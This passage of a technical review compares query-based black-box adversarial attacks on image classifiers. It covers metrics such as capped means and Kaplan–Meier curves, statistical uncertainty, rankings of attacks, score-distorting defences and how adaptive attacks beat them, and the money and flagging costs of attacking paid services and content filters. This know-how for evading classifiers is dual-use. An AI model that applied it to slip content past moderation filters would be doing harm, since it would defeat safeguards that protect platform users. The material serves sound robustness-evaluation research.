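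| Surrogate's gradient only | 39.8% | 152 | 6,080 |
| SWITCH | 90.0% | 490 | 1,441 |
| SWITCH-RGF | 100% | 555 | 555 |

The capped mean reverses the order of the mean over successes. Ma and colleagues report means that count each failure as 10,000 queries in their supplement, while their main tables contain only means over successes. Li and colleagues report both kinds and warn that the mean over successes can mislead when an attack has a low success rate.

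The capped mean has its own weakness, which is that it depends heavily on the budget. Failures account for 6,020 of the 6,080 queries in the first row. When the budget is large and many attacks fail, the capped mean is only slightly more than the failure rate multiplied by $Q$.

Neither average shows when the successes occur. SWITCH's successful attacks took a median of 67 queries, so it had fooled the classifier on about 45% of all images within 67 queries. SWITCH-RGF took 369 queries to reach 50%. SWITCH is the better choice for an attacker with 100 queries and SWITCH-RGF for one with 10,000, but only the success curves show where the better choice changes.

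Success curves show each attack's success rate at a given number of queries. RayS and ADBA both succeed on about 99% of images with 10,000 queries, but Wang and colleagues report roughly 80% for RayS and 90% for ADBA at 1,000. The curves also show how many queries each attack needs to reach a given success rate.

*Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget* (2020) compares how many queries different attacks need to reach the same success rate. Its attack uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past replies and uses it to choose the next query. On CIFAR-10, Sign-OPT needed five times as many queries to match this attack's success rate. On MNIST, the competing attacks did not match it even with 50 times as many queries.

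### Restricting the comparison to shared successes

Averaging only over images on which every attack succeeded also removes the effect of unequal success rates. Andriushchenko and colleagues did this when comparing Square Attack, Bandits and SimBA's cosine version in l2 attacks on ResNet-50, with a bound of 5 and a budget of 10,000 queries. The capped means are again calculated from the published figures.

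| Attack | Failure rate | Mean on its own successes | Mean on shared successes | Capped mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 0.7% | 616 | 287 | 682 |
| SimBA | 12.7% | 582 | 563 | 1,778 |

SimBA seems to need slightly fewer queries when each attack's mean covers only the images it solved, but Square Attack needs about half as many as SimBA on the images that all three attacks solved. The difference was larger on Inception-v3, where Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and SimBA 651 on their own successes, but 352 and 647 on the images all three solved.

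Given the three failure rates, the shared successes on ResNet-50 make up between 79.8% and 87.3% of the images. Square Attack's overall mean of 616 queries implies that its successes on the remaining images averaged between about 2,000 and 3,000 queries. A mean over shared successes leaves these out, so it measures an attack's speed only on images where every attack in the comparison succeeds. Adding another weak attack could therefore change the means of all the original attacks, even if none of them were run again.

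This measure also does not count extra successes. Suppose a third attack, C, solves the six easy images in the ten-image example after 70 queries each and fails on the other four. On the images that both B and C solve, C looks better because its mean is 70 queries and B's is 80. But B solves three more images and has a lower capped mean, 418 compared with 442.

Moon and colleagues use a related measure, averaging each attack's queries over the images that NES attacked successfully, because they regard NES as the weakest baseline. They consider this fairer than the ordinary mean, which penalises an attack for succeeding on difficult images just before the budget runs out. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 20,000 queries, their attack averaged 247 queries on these images, compared with 520 for Bandits and 2,872 for NES.

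Moon and colleagues' attack solved 48.0% of the 1,000 images, averaging 1,261 queries per success. NES solved only 29.5%. The average of 247 queries covers only images that NES also solved, so it leaves out at least 185 of the Moon attack's 480 successes. If the Moon attack solved every image that NES did, those 185 took about 2,900 queries each on average.

The method also assumes that NES is the weakest attack, which was not true in the targeted ImageNet tests. With a budget of 100,000 queries, NES succeeded on 99.7% of images and Bandits on 92.3%. Bandits' mean query count is 26,421 both on its own successes and on the images that NES solved, so the second mean must also exclude Bandits' failures. Counting each failure as 100,000 queries would raise the second mean to about 32,000.

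### How the budget changes the mean

A larger budget can raise the mean on successes even if the attack doesn't change, because it adds successes that took many queries. In the ten-image example, reducing the budget from 1,000 to 800 would turn B's three slowest successes into failures, which would lower its mean on successes from 353 to 80 and its success rate from 90% to 60%.

For Bandits on ResNet-50 under an l2 bound of 5, Li and colleagues obtained a mean of 621 queries with $Q=2{,}000$ and a success rate of 74.7%, while Andriushchenko and colleagues obtained a mean of 939 with $Q=10{,}000$ and a success rate of 93.2%.

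The budget can't explain the whole difference. If both results came from the same success curve, the extra 18.5% of images would account for the difference between the two totals:

$$\frac{0.932\times939-0.747\times621}{0.932-0.747}\approx2{,}220.$$

Each of these images must take between 2,000 and 10,000 queries, so an average of 2,220 would require nearly all the attacks on them to succeed just after the smaller budget ran out. More likely, the tests also differed in other ways. They used different samples of images, and Andriushchenko and colleagues corrected the error in the Bandits code.

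For Bandits on ResNet-50, Guo and colleagues report a third mean of 5,251 queries, with a success rate of 80.5%. Even if that mean counted each failure as 10,000 queries, the successful attacks would still average about 4,100. A baseline's query count copied from another paper may therefore be several times higher or lower than the same attack would need in a new test.

### Failures as incomplete observations

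A failed run shows only that success would take more than $Q$ queries. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Medical trials that end while some patients are still alive also produce censored observations, and the statistical methods used to analyse them also apply to query counts.

The full mean of $T_i$ is usually impossible to estimate, because the failures don't show how many more queries the attack would have needed. For some images, no adversarial example may exist within the perturbation bound. The restricted mean averages $\min(T_i,Q)$ instead, so it equals the capped mean. It is the average number of queries used by an attacker who stops at $Q$, so counting a failure as $Q$ doesn't assume that the attack would have succeeded on the next query.

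If every unsuccessful run reaches the full budget, the ordinary success curve already handles censoring correctly. Runs that stop early need more care, for example if a service goes offline. The Kaplan–Meier method uses such a run for as long as it lasted and then drops it. At each query count $t_j$ with at least one success, let $s_j$ be the number of successes and $r_j$ the number of runs still active just before it. The estimated success curve is

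$$\hat S(q)=1-\prod_{t_j\le q}\left(1-\frac{s_j}{r_j}\right).$$

Here is an example with ten runs and a budget of 1,000, in which an outage stops two of the runs after 300 queries:

| Queries | Active runs | Event | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | Four succeed | 40% |
| 300 | 6 | Outage stops two | 40% |
| 500 | 4 | Two succeed | 70% |
| 1,000 | 2 | Budget runs out | 70% |

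Half of the four remaining runs succeed at 500 queries, so the share of runs without a success falls from 60% to 30%. Counting the two interrupted runs as failures would give a success rate of 60%, and leaving them out would give 75%. The restricted mean is the area under the curve of the share without a success, which is $100\times1+400\times0.6+500\times0.3=490$ queries.

This method assumes that the interrupted runs were no harder or easier than those that continued. That is reasonable if the cause was a random outage, but not if the attack stopped for lack of progress or the service blocked a suspicious user. A run that the attack stopped for lack of progress should count as a failure at $Q$.

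If an attack adapts its schedule to $Q$, as Square Attack does, the early part of a long run's curve is valid only for the schedule used in that run.

### How uncertain a result is

The success rate on a sample of $n$ images has a standard error of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the measured rate. PPBA's 84.8% on 1,000 images gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.848\times0.152}{1000}}\approx0.0114.$$

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 2.2 percentage points, so the plausible range is 82.6% to 87.0%. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 5,000 images.

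Success rates measured on small samples are much less certain. Li and colleagues report that PPBA succeeded on 84% of 50 images against Google's Cloud Vision service. The 95% Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples, runs from about 71% to 92%.

The simple formula also fails at 0% and 100%, where it gives a margin of zero. Square Attack had no failures on ResNet-50 under l∞, but with about 1,000 images, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

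The standard error of the capped mean is the standard deviation of the capped counts divided by $\sqrt n$. Papers rarely publish that standard deviation, but a reader can calculate its largest possible value, because numbers between 0 and $Q$ with mean $C$ have a variance of at most $C(Q-C)$.

This gives a useful check on the benefit of PPBA's learned weights. On ResNet-50, PPBA had a capped mean of 668 queries and its unweighted version, PRBA, had 790. Treating the two sets of runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is at most

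$$\sqrt{\frac{668\times1{,}332+790\times1{,}210}{1000}}\approx43.$$

The 95% margin is therefore at most about 84 queries, which is less than the measured difference of 122. On VGG-16, the margin is at most about 80, also less than the difference of 115. On Inception-v3, the margin could be as large as 87 and the difference is only 67, so the published averages are not enough to tell whether the weights helped.

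### Comparing attacks on the same images

Two attacks tested on the same images usually find the same ones difficult. A paired comparison uses this by first calculating the difference for each image,

$$d_i=\min(T_i^A,Q)-\min(T_i^B,Q),$$

and then the mean and standard error of these differences.

In the example with attacks A and B, the difference is 20 queries on six images, 100 on three and 0 on one. The mean difference is 42, the same as the difference between the capped means, and its standard error is about 13. Treating the two sets of ten counts as unrelated would give a standard error of about 202, far too large to detect a difference of 42. For targeted attacks, pairing also requires both attacks to use the same target class for each image, as in Moon and colleagues' tests.

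A comparison of two attacks' success rates depends only on the images that exactly one of them solves. On ResNet-50, PPBA succeeded on 19 more images than PRBA. That difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance if PPBA alone solved 24 images and PRBA alone solved 5, but it could easily be luck if the numbers were 85 and 66. The published rates of 84.8% and 82.9% fit both cases, so a reader needs the results for individual images to know which is true.

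Random attacks can also give different results on the same image between runs. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the l2 version of Square Attack on ResNet-50 with ten random seeds. Successful attacks took a mean of 638 queries, with a standard deviation of 12 between runs. The paper's main result of 616 queries is nearly two standard deviations below that mean. Results can vary more on robust models. On an adversarially trained MNIST classifier under l∞, the mean was 299 queries with a standard deviation of 47, even though robust accuracy varied by only 0.1 points.

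These standard deviations measure the attack's randomness on one fixed set of images, not how much the result would change with different images. Running the attack on 100 images with ten seeds each doesn't provide 1,000 independent observations, so it is better to average the capped counts across seeds for each image, then calculate the standard error across images. Counting an image as solved if any of its ten runs succeeds would measure an attack with ten restarts and ten times the query budget.

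*GRAPE* (2026), which tests a Bayesian optimisation method on adversarial attacks, reports the number of queries to the first success and the success rate at a fixed budget. It compares methods with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether positive and negative differences are balanced. Using ranks prevents a few very large differences from dominating the result.

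*GRAPE* pairs the results by run, so the number of runs limits what the test can detect. With five runs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/2^5=0.0625$, even if one method wins every time. A p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold requires at least six runs.

### What to report

A reader can check a claim of query efficiency if the paper provides:

- the attacker's access, the goal (targeted or untargeted), the norm, the perturbation bound and the query budget
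- the counting rule, including success checks, repeated queries and restarts, with any queries used for tuning or surrogate training listed separately
- the number of images, how the evaluators chose them, and whether they excluded images that the target already got wrong
- the success rate with its margin of error
- the success curve up to the full budget
- the capped mean, alongside the mean and median on successes
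- the number of images behind any average over shared successes
- paired differences with their standard error, if the attacks ran on the same images
- the number of random seeds and how much the results varied between them
- the reason for any run that ended before the budget ran out
- a file with the query count for each image and seed, with failures marked, from which readers can calculate the other measures themselves

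## Comparing the optimisers

A comparison of two optimisers is fair only if both attacks use the same images, trained target model, type of model output, norm, perturbation bound and query budget. Both attackers must also have the same prior knowledge, such as access to a surrogate model. This condition is the easiest to miss because the query count doesn't include the use of a surrogate.

The Google Cloud Vision results for SimBA and PPBA show how little a comparison across papers can prove. PPBA's success rate was about 14 percentage points higher, and Li and colleagues report a mean of 314 queries per successful attack. But the images were different, the service may have changed between the tests, and PPBA worked under an l∞ bound of 16/255, while SimBA's basic form has no fixed bound. Each test used only 50 images, so the difference in success rate could also be due to chance.

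### What the attacker knows beforehand

Suya and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker can query the target before submitting a final image, what each reply contains, and how much data the attacker starts with and how good it is. They also record whether the attacker has pretrained models. They found that some papers compare a new attack with baselines that had fewer of these resources. When they gave surrogate models to one such baseline, which had been weaker than the new attack, the result overturned the original paper's claim.

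The 2019 test of P-RGF shows how much a surrogate can contribute to an apparent win. On ResNet-50, P-RGF with tiles needed 280 fewer queries than Bandits, which had no surrogate. Without its surrogate, the same attack needed only 83 fewer than Bandits. A fairer comparison would give Bandits the same surrogate, for example by starting its running guess at the surrogate's gradient instead of at zero.

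An evaluator can often let every attack use a surrogate model. The attack can start from an image that already fools the surrogate, or draw its steps from directions derived from the surrogate. Neither change requires a new optimiser.

More detailed replies don't guarantee a better attack either: in the top-1 test described earlier, a label-only attack mostly won.

Suya and colleagues also recommend comparing attacks by running time on the attacker's computer. Their evidence comes from transfer attacks, which papers usually compare at a fixed number of iterations. Some of these attacks could run more iterations and succeed more often if all were given equal time. Running time also matters for query-based attacks, since full CMA-ES can need few queries but take far longer than a simple random search.

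### The 2020 tests

The section on weighted sampling gives Li and colleagues' l2 results for PPBA and three older attacks. Under an l∞ bound of 0.05, with the same budget of 2,000 queries, the success rates and capped means were:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 68.7%, 1,222 | 77.7%, 1,026 | 51.2%, 1,411 |
| Bandits, both priors | 84.9%, 648 | 87.7%, 454 | 59.9%, 1,162 |
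| SimBA, cosine version | 88.4%, 797 | 91.9%, 667 | 64.2%, 1,190 |
| PPBA | 96.6%, 481 | 98.2%, 367 | 67.9%, 1,026 |

PPBA ranked first on every model by both measures. Bandits had a lower capped mean than SimBA on all three models but succeeded less often, so the order of the other attacks depends on whether a tester prioritises speed or final success.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack under the same l∞ bound with a budget of 10,000 queries. One of its competitors was SignHunter, a 2020 attack that sets blocks of the image to +ε or −ε, keeps the changes that reduce the loss, and moves on to smaller blocks. These capped means are calculated from the published failure rates and means:

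| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 857 | 586 | 1,264 |
| Moon and colleagues' attack | – | – | 861 |
| CMA | 270 | 229 | 705 |
| Diagonal CMA, changes of ±ε only | 532 | 260 | 644 |
| SignHunter | 139 | 125 | 566 |
| Square Attack | 73 | 31 | 226 |

The rows are not all strictly comparable. The figure for Moon and colleagues' attack comes from their own paper, and the Inception-v3 figures for the two CMA versions match those that Meunier and colleagues obtained on 10,000 images. However, different images are unlikely to explain a threefold gap. Square Attack also led during the first 200 queries, even against an attack based on Bayesian optimisation, a method meant for small query budgets.

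### PPBA against Square Attack

Li and colleagues did not test Square Attack, SignHunter or CMA-ES, and Andriushchenko and colleagues did not include PPBA or NES in their comparison. PPBA and Square Attack can still be compared indirectly using the published figures, because both groups attacked ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 with the same bounds.

Capping Square Attack's runs at 2,000 queries would lower each image's query count or leave it unchanged. Its capped mean under l∞ would therefore be at most 73 on ResNet-50 and 226 on Inception-v3, compared with 481 and 1,026 for PPBA. The two groups used different images, but that should not produce gaps this large. Li and colleagues' sample may also contain images the classifier already got wrong, which would have made PPBA look better.

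The l2 results are inconclusive. Counting Square Attack's failures as 2,000 queries gives it a capped mean of at most 626 on ResNet-50, compared with 668 for PPBA, and at most 1,164 on Inception-v3, compared with 1,051 for PPBA. Square Attack's true capped means would be lower, since some of its successes took more than 2,000 queries, but the published averages don't show by how much.

Under l∞, then, a well-chosen fixed distribution of steps probably beats PPBA's learned one by a wide margin. Because the two attacks also use different patterns, this means that the choice of pattern can matter far more than the 6% to 17% that the weights saved within PPBA, not that learning from past steps is useless.

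### When gradients are masked

The ranking of the attacks can change on models with masked gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST classifier that used logit squeezing, a defence that keeps the logits small during training. With up to 20,000 queries, Square Attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2.6%, while Bandits reduced it to 37.3% and SignHunter to 65.7%. A gradient-based attack with 10,000 restarts reduced it to 5.0%.

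SignHunter was Square Attack's closest competitor on ordinary ImageNet models, but it did much worse than Square Attack in the l2 test on MNIST described earlier. At a bound of 2.5, SignHunter left the model with 94.9% accuracy, while Square Attack left it with 2.4%. SignHunter's l2 version changes every pixel by the same amount, so it cannot concentrate the perturbation on a few important pixels. A ranking on ordinary models is therefore a poor guide to which attack will expose a faulty defence.

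### BlackboxBench and the 2026 comparisons

BlackboxBench tests many more attacks with the same procedure. Its 2025 version contains 29 query-based attacks and 30 transfer attacks, which Zheng and colleagues rebuilt from shared components. They ran 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, each testing one attack against one target model in one setting.

MCG ranked first among score-based attacks and CISA among decision-based ones. MCG, P-RGF, BASES and CG-Attack all use a surrogate, and Zheng and colleagues found that these attacks made better use of both queries and the perturbation bound. The ranking therefore measures the optimiser and the surrogate together. This is a good reason to use a surrogate if one is available, but a tester without one needs a ranking that compares only attacks without surrogates.

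Query efficiency also depends on the target model. ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, and the transformer ViT-B/16 resisted query-based attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to smoother decision boundaries. They also found that images far from the boundary needed more queries across a variety of attacks, so a test set with more of these images would raise the average query count even on the same model.

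A strong attack may succeed almost as often against a transformer as against a convolutional network. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, with undefended models, an l∞ bound of 0.05 and 1,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded on 99.5% of images against ResNet-50 and 97.9% against ViT-B/16. The success rate of Bandits fell from 87.1% to 76.5%.

*Random Logit Scaling* used BlackboxBench's code to run Square Attack and NES on the same images, a comparison that neither 2020 test included. On an undefended ResNet-50, with an l∞ bound of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries, the capped means were 74 queries for Square Attack, 314 for SignHunter, 466 for Bandits and 1,463 for NES. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, they were 115, 213, 213 and 397, in the same order.

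Square Attack again performed best, but the other figures varied widely between tests, so the ranking within one test is more reliable than any single count. On ResNet-50, SignHunter's mean query count for successful attacks rose from 129 in 2020 to 314 in 2026, while Bandits' fell from 727 to 428. Square Attack's mean was 73 and 74 in these two tests but 134 in the Gradient Confusion paper, even though that test capped attacks at 1,000 queries.

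### How random scores mislead each family

A defender can make score-based attacks harder by changing the scores the model returns. Random Logit Scaling draws a new random positive factor $m$ for every query, from a range such as 0.5 to 10, and multiplies all the logits by it. This keeps the highest class the highest, so the model's accuracy doesn't change.

The table shows a made-up example of a search on the logit margin with three classes. The last column divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits.

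| Image | True logits (cat, dog, fox) | True margin | $m$ | Reported margin | Margin ÷ gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Proposal 1 | 2.2, 1.0, 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Proposal 2 | 1.8, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.40 | 0.44 |

Random search accepts proposal 1, which makes the image worse, because a small $m$ makes its margin look low. It then rejects proposal 2, a real improvement. It also keeps the false score of 0.72 as its threshold, so later proposals must score below that to be accepted. An image with a true margin of 0.8 scores below 0.72 only if $m$ is below 0.9, which happens about 4% of the time.

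For a gradient estimate, as explained earlier, the danger is that a small step magnifies any noise in the scores. Suppose the margin at the current image has a slope of 0.5 along some direction, and the attacker queries both sides with a step of 0.001. The true margins are 1.0005 and 0.9995, which give the correct slope. If the two factors are 3 and 2, the reported margins are 3.0015 and 1.9990, and the estimated slope is

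$$\frac{3.0015-1.9990}{0.002}\approx501 .$$

Another pair could just as easily give −501, so the errors would eventually average out. With factors between 0.5 and 10, it would take about 550,000 pairs to make the noise in the average as small as the slope. A step of 0.05 would reduce this to about 220 pairs.

Evolutionary search would have trouble ranking its candidates, and an elite with a falsely low loss could survive for many generations. PPBA would record false successes in its counts. Averaging over many trials would reduce those errors, but PPBA's accept-or-reject step would still have the same problem as random search. Label-only attacks are unaffected because the labels don't change.

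*Random Logit Scaling* compares the defence with three others that add noise to the input, to the logits or to the features inside the network. These are success rates on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 1,000 images, an l∞ bound of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries:

| Defence | NES | Bandits | SignHunter | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise on the input (weaker setting) | 97.0% | 53.2% | 64.5% | 85.9% |
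| Noise on the logits | 78.4% | 82.3% | 76.5% | 87.8% |
| Noise on the features | 79.6% | 67.5% | 58.0% | 77.5% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 57.8% | 54.2% | 24.5% | 59.6% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 56.9% | 27.5% | 21.4% | 48.5% |

NES performed better than the slope calculation suggests. This may be because it discards each estimate after a single step, while random search keeps a false score and Bandits carries a false measurement into its running guess. NES also moves every pixel by a fixed amount even when the estimated direction is meaningless, and some images may be vulnerable to such noise.

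Under the widest scaling range, Square Attack's successful runs took a mean of 14 queries. Nearly all of these successes must have come at the start, before false scores stopped the search. The three noise defences make the labels random, so a success may be one lucky reply. A tester should query the final image several times before counting it as a success.

### Whether the 2026 defences survive an informed attacker

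A defence may look strong only because the attack was not designed for it. AAA, a defence from 2022, modifies the logits so that the attacker's loss rises and falls in waves and the search gets stuck in a false minimum. *Random Logit Scaling* introduces an attack called Pendulum, which reverses direction after a fixed number of consecutive failures and starts accepting steps that raise the loss. Adding this rule to Square Attack raised its success rate against AAA on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 81.4%, but the average number of queries per successful attack rose from 115 to 2,946.

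To test logit scaling, the paper averages $k$ replies for each proposal and stops after 1,000 proposals. With $k=10$ and a range of 0.5 to 10, Square Attack succeeded on 55.5% of CIFAR-10 images, up from 40.5% without averaging, but it could use up to 10,000 queries instead of 1,000. In the paper's main test on the same model, the ordinary attack with 10,000 queries succeeded on 59.9% of a smaller sample. Averaging therefore gave no clear benefit for the same number of queries, and the test can't show how well the defence would work against a better-adapted attack.

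An attacker can respond more directly by choosing a loss that cancels $m$. In the invented example, the last column ranks all three images correctly because the same factor multiplies both the margin and the gap. AutoAttack already uses a ratio of this kind in one of its gradient-based attacks. The threat model in *Random Logit Scaling* lets the attacker see the scaled logits, so the attacker can compute this ratio. If the service returned only probabilities, their logarithms would give the same differences between logits, except where rounding has turned small probabilities into zero. The paper's adaptive attack uses averaging instead.

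The scaling also makes the confidence scores less reliable. On CIFAR-10, it raised the calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%. According to the paper, the defence comes with no guarantee and does little against label-only attacks.

The Gradient Confusion defence uses no randomness. For each query, it searches for a set of probabilities that keeps the top class but makes the attacker's loss slope in a misleading direction. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, under an l∞ bound of 0.05 and with 1,000 queries, it cut Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%, compared with 47.3% for logit scaling and 43.4% for AAA. AAA was the better defence on ViT-B/16, where Square Attack succeeded on 26.7% of images against it and 33.8% against Gradient Confusion.

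The paper's theory explains only part of this effect. If the false gradient makes an angle θ with the true one, a very small random step is wrongly accepted or rejected with probability θ/180°. The average angle on ten CIFAR-10 images was 25° to 28°, which gives an error rate of about 15%. A direction 28° off still gives 88% of the possible progress, so this alone shouldn't stop most attacks. The bound also contains a correction that grows with the step size and the number of dimensions, so it may not apply to Square Attack's large steps. The altered scores probably also create false minima that trap the search.

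The adaptive tests of Gradient Confusion are weak as well. On ViT-B/16, averaging succeeded on 24.0% of images and Pendulum on 30.1%, both below the ordinary attack's 33.8%. Averaging can't help against a defence that always gives the same reply to the same image, and Pendulum was designed to beat AAA. The defence also makes each prediction take about 15% longer. It changed the ImageNet probabilities by an average total of 0.58, compared with 0.33 for logit scaling.

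Both defences preserve the label, so an attacker can switch to a label-only attack. *Random Logit Scaling* argues that such attacks need thousands of queries, but under the same l∞ bound, ADBA-md averaged 686 queries on an ordinary ResNet-50, only about nine times Square Attack's mean. The two figures come from different tests, but they suggest that hiding or distorting the scores increases the number of queries an attack needs without preventing the attack.

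### Choosing an optimiser

Suya and colleagues surveyed work up to 2023 and found that gradient estimation tends to work better for minimising the perturbation, and gradient-free methods for staying within a fixed bound, especially under l∞. The later results mostly agree. In the table, "strong" means that separate groups reached the same result, "moderate" means a direct comparison from a single group, and "weak" means a preliminary or indirect result.

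| Access | Budget and target | First choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores, no surrogate | Untargeted, l∞, up to 10,000 queries | Square Attack | Strong: it led in tests from 2020 and 2026, on convolutional networks and a transformer |
| All scores, no surrogate | Untargeted, l2, up to 10,000 queries | Square Attack | Moderate: it beat Bandits and SimBA, but its order relative to PPBA is unclear |
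| All scores, no surrogate | Targeted, l∞, 2,500 queries | Square Attack with learned sizes and colours | Moderate: a large gain over the original, but it needs training on a model of the attacker's own |
| All scores, no surrogate | Targeted, l∞, up to 100,000 queries | CMA-ES on tiles | Moderate: it beat other evolutionary methods on one model, but takes long to run |
| All scores, no surrogate | A few changed pixels | BruSLeAttack | Moderate: a clear lead over Sparse-RS in targeted attacks, a small one in untargeted attacks |
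| All scores and a good surrogate | Fixed bound | MCG or P-RGF | Moderate: BlackboxBench favours surrogate-assisted attacks, but not all its baselines had a surrogate |
| Top-k scores | Targeted, up to 100,000 queries | A label-only attack | Weak: one preliminary experiment |
| Labels only | Untargeted, l∞, up to 10,000 queries | ADBA-md | Moderate: it beat RayS in its designers' own tests |
| Labels only, no surrogate | Smallest l2 distance, 10,000 to 20,000 queries | ARS-OPT in a reduced space | Moderate: good results on two models in its designers' tests, with QEBA close behind or ahead on one |
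| Labels and a good surrogate | Smallest l2 distance, up to 10,000 queries | PARS-OPT | Moderate: it depends on how well the surrogate matches the target |
| Distorted scores, unchanged labels | Untargeted, l∞ | ADBA-md, or Square Attack with a loss that cancels the distortion | Weak: inferred from how the defences work and from tests on undefended models |
| Full access to the model | Checking for masked gradients | Square Attack alongside gradient-based attacks | Strong: it exposed errors in several defences that gradient-based attacks missed |

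## What a query costs

Two attacks that use the same number of queries can differ widely in expense and risk. A query to a model on the attacker's own computer takes a fraction of a second of computing time. The same query to a commercial service costs money, and on a platform that filters harmful content it may get the attacker's account suspended.

### Paying for each image

Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries when Li and colleagues tested PPBA on its Cloud Vision service in 2020. The attack succeeded on 42 of 50 images with a mean of 314 queries, or about $0.47 per successful attack.

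That figure leaves out the failures, which the attacker also pays for. With a price $p$ per query, success rate $S$, mean on successes $M$ and budget $Q$, the cost per success is the price times the capped mean $C$, divided by the success rate:

$$\frac{pC}{S}=p\left(M+\frac{1-S}{S}\,Q\right).$$

The paper doesn't state the query budget for this test. If it was 2,000, as in the main experiments, the eight failures used 16,000 queries and the 42 successes about 13,200. Counting both, each success would have cost $1.04, more than twice the figure based on successes alone.

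Google Cloud Vision's price has hardly changed. In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* listed the first 1,000 images each month as free, enough for about three successful PPBA attacks at the average query count. Further images were $1.50 per 1,000 up to five million and $1.00 per 1,000 after that. In October 2026, Google Cloud's *Vision AI* page still listed the free allowance and a discount above five million. Google bills each image separately, even when one request contains several, and charges again for each extra feature, such as face detection.

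At these prices, if a paid service were as easy to fool as the undefended ResNet-50 tested in 2026, attacking 1,000 images would cost about $111 with Square Attack (74 queries per image) and $2,195 with NES (1,463 queries per image).

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that some earlier tests on commercial services used only three to five images because of the cost. Even if an attack succeeded on all five images, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate would run from 57% to 100%.

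### Surrogates, computing time and waiting

A surrogate model adds a fixed cost that the attacker can spread over many images. Suppose an attacker pays for 30,000 queries to the target to label the surrogate's training images, and the surrogate then saves 300 queries per attack. The labels cost $45 and each attack saves $0.45, so the attacker breaks even after 100 images, not counting the computation needed to train the surrogate.

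*From Head to Tail* (2025) reports query counts for a different task, model inversion, which uses a model's outputs to reconstruct images like those in its training data. One attack, Mirror, uses 100,000 queries for setup and 20,000 for each target. Another, RLBMI, needs no setup but uses 80,000 queries per target. RLBMI uses fewer queries for a single target (80,000 against 120,000), but Mirror uses fewer for two or more. For ten targets, RLBMI uses 800,000 queries and Mirror uses 300,000. A comparison should therefore state how many targets share the setup queries.

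Work on the attacker's own model doesn't add to the query count, but it can be substantial. The learned version of Square Attack was trained using ten million evaluations. Buying that many from Google in one month would cost about $12,500, while running them on a local model takes only computing time.

For a tester who owns the classifier, computing time is the main resource any attack uses, and the query count is only a rough guide to it. STROKE, for example, used about half as many queries per image as Sparse-RS but took less than a third of the time.

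Paid services also limit how fast an attacker can send queries. In August 2026, Google Cloud's default limit was 1,800 label-detection images per minute for each project. PPBA's average of 314 queries would therefore take at least 10 seconds. The 1.2 million queries that the Boundary Attack needed to converge on ResNet-50 would take at least 11 hours and cost about $1,800.

An attack that waits for each reply before choosing its next query may never reach that limit. Suppose each call takes half a second, regardless of how many images it contains. RIBA's average of 107 queries on CIFAR-10 would take 54 seconds and cost $0.16 if sent one at a time. In batches of eight, the attack needs more queries, so it would cost $0.29, but it would take only 12 seconds. Comparing query counts alone would favour the slower version.

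### Flagged queries

Debenedetti and colleagues consider classifiers that filter out unwanted content, such as malware or explicit images. A query counts as flagged if the classifier assigns it to a forbidden class, regardless of its actual content. A harmless photo of a puppy is flagged if the filter rejects it, and a successful adversarial example is unflagged.

An unflagged query costs the attacker little beyond the usual charge or delay. A flagged query can also lead to a restriction or suspension, so the total cost is

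$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $c_0$ is the base cost of every query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of a flagged one. $Q_{\text{total}}$ includes the flagged queries, so they incur both costs.

Debenedetti and colleagues measured both counts in untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50. ImageNet has no forbidden classes, so they treated each image's original class as flagged. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to reach a median distance of 10 under l2 or 8/255 under l∞. OPT, the predecessor of Sign-OPT, measures the distance to the boundary along each random direction.

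| Norm | Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2 | OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| l2 | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| l2 | Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| l2 | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| l∞ | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| l∞ | RayS | 328 | 244 | 74% |

OPT makes 2.1 times as many total queries as the Boundary Attack but only 1.3 times as many flagged queries, because the classifier flags a much larger share of the Boundary Attack's queries. The order of the attacks is the same under both norms. An attack with fewer total queries and fewer flagged queries has a lower total cost for any positive $c_0$ and $c_{\text{flagged}}$, so no choice of these values could reverse the order in this table.

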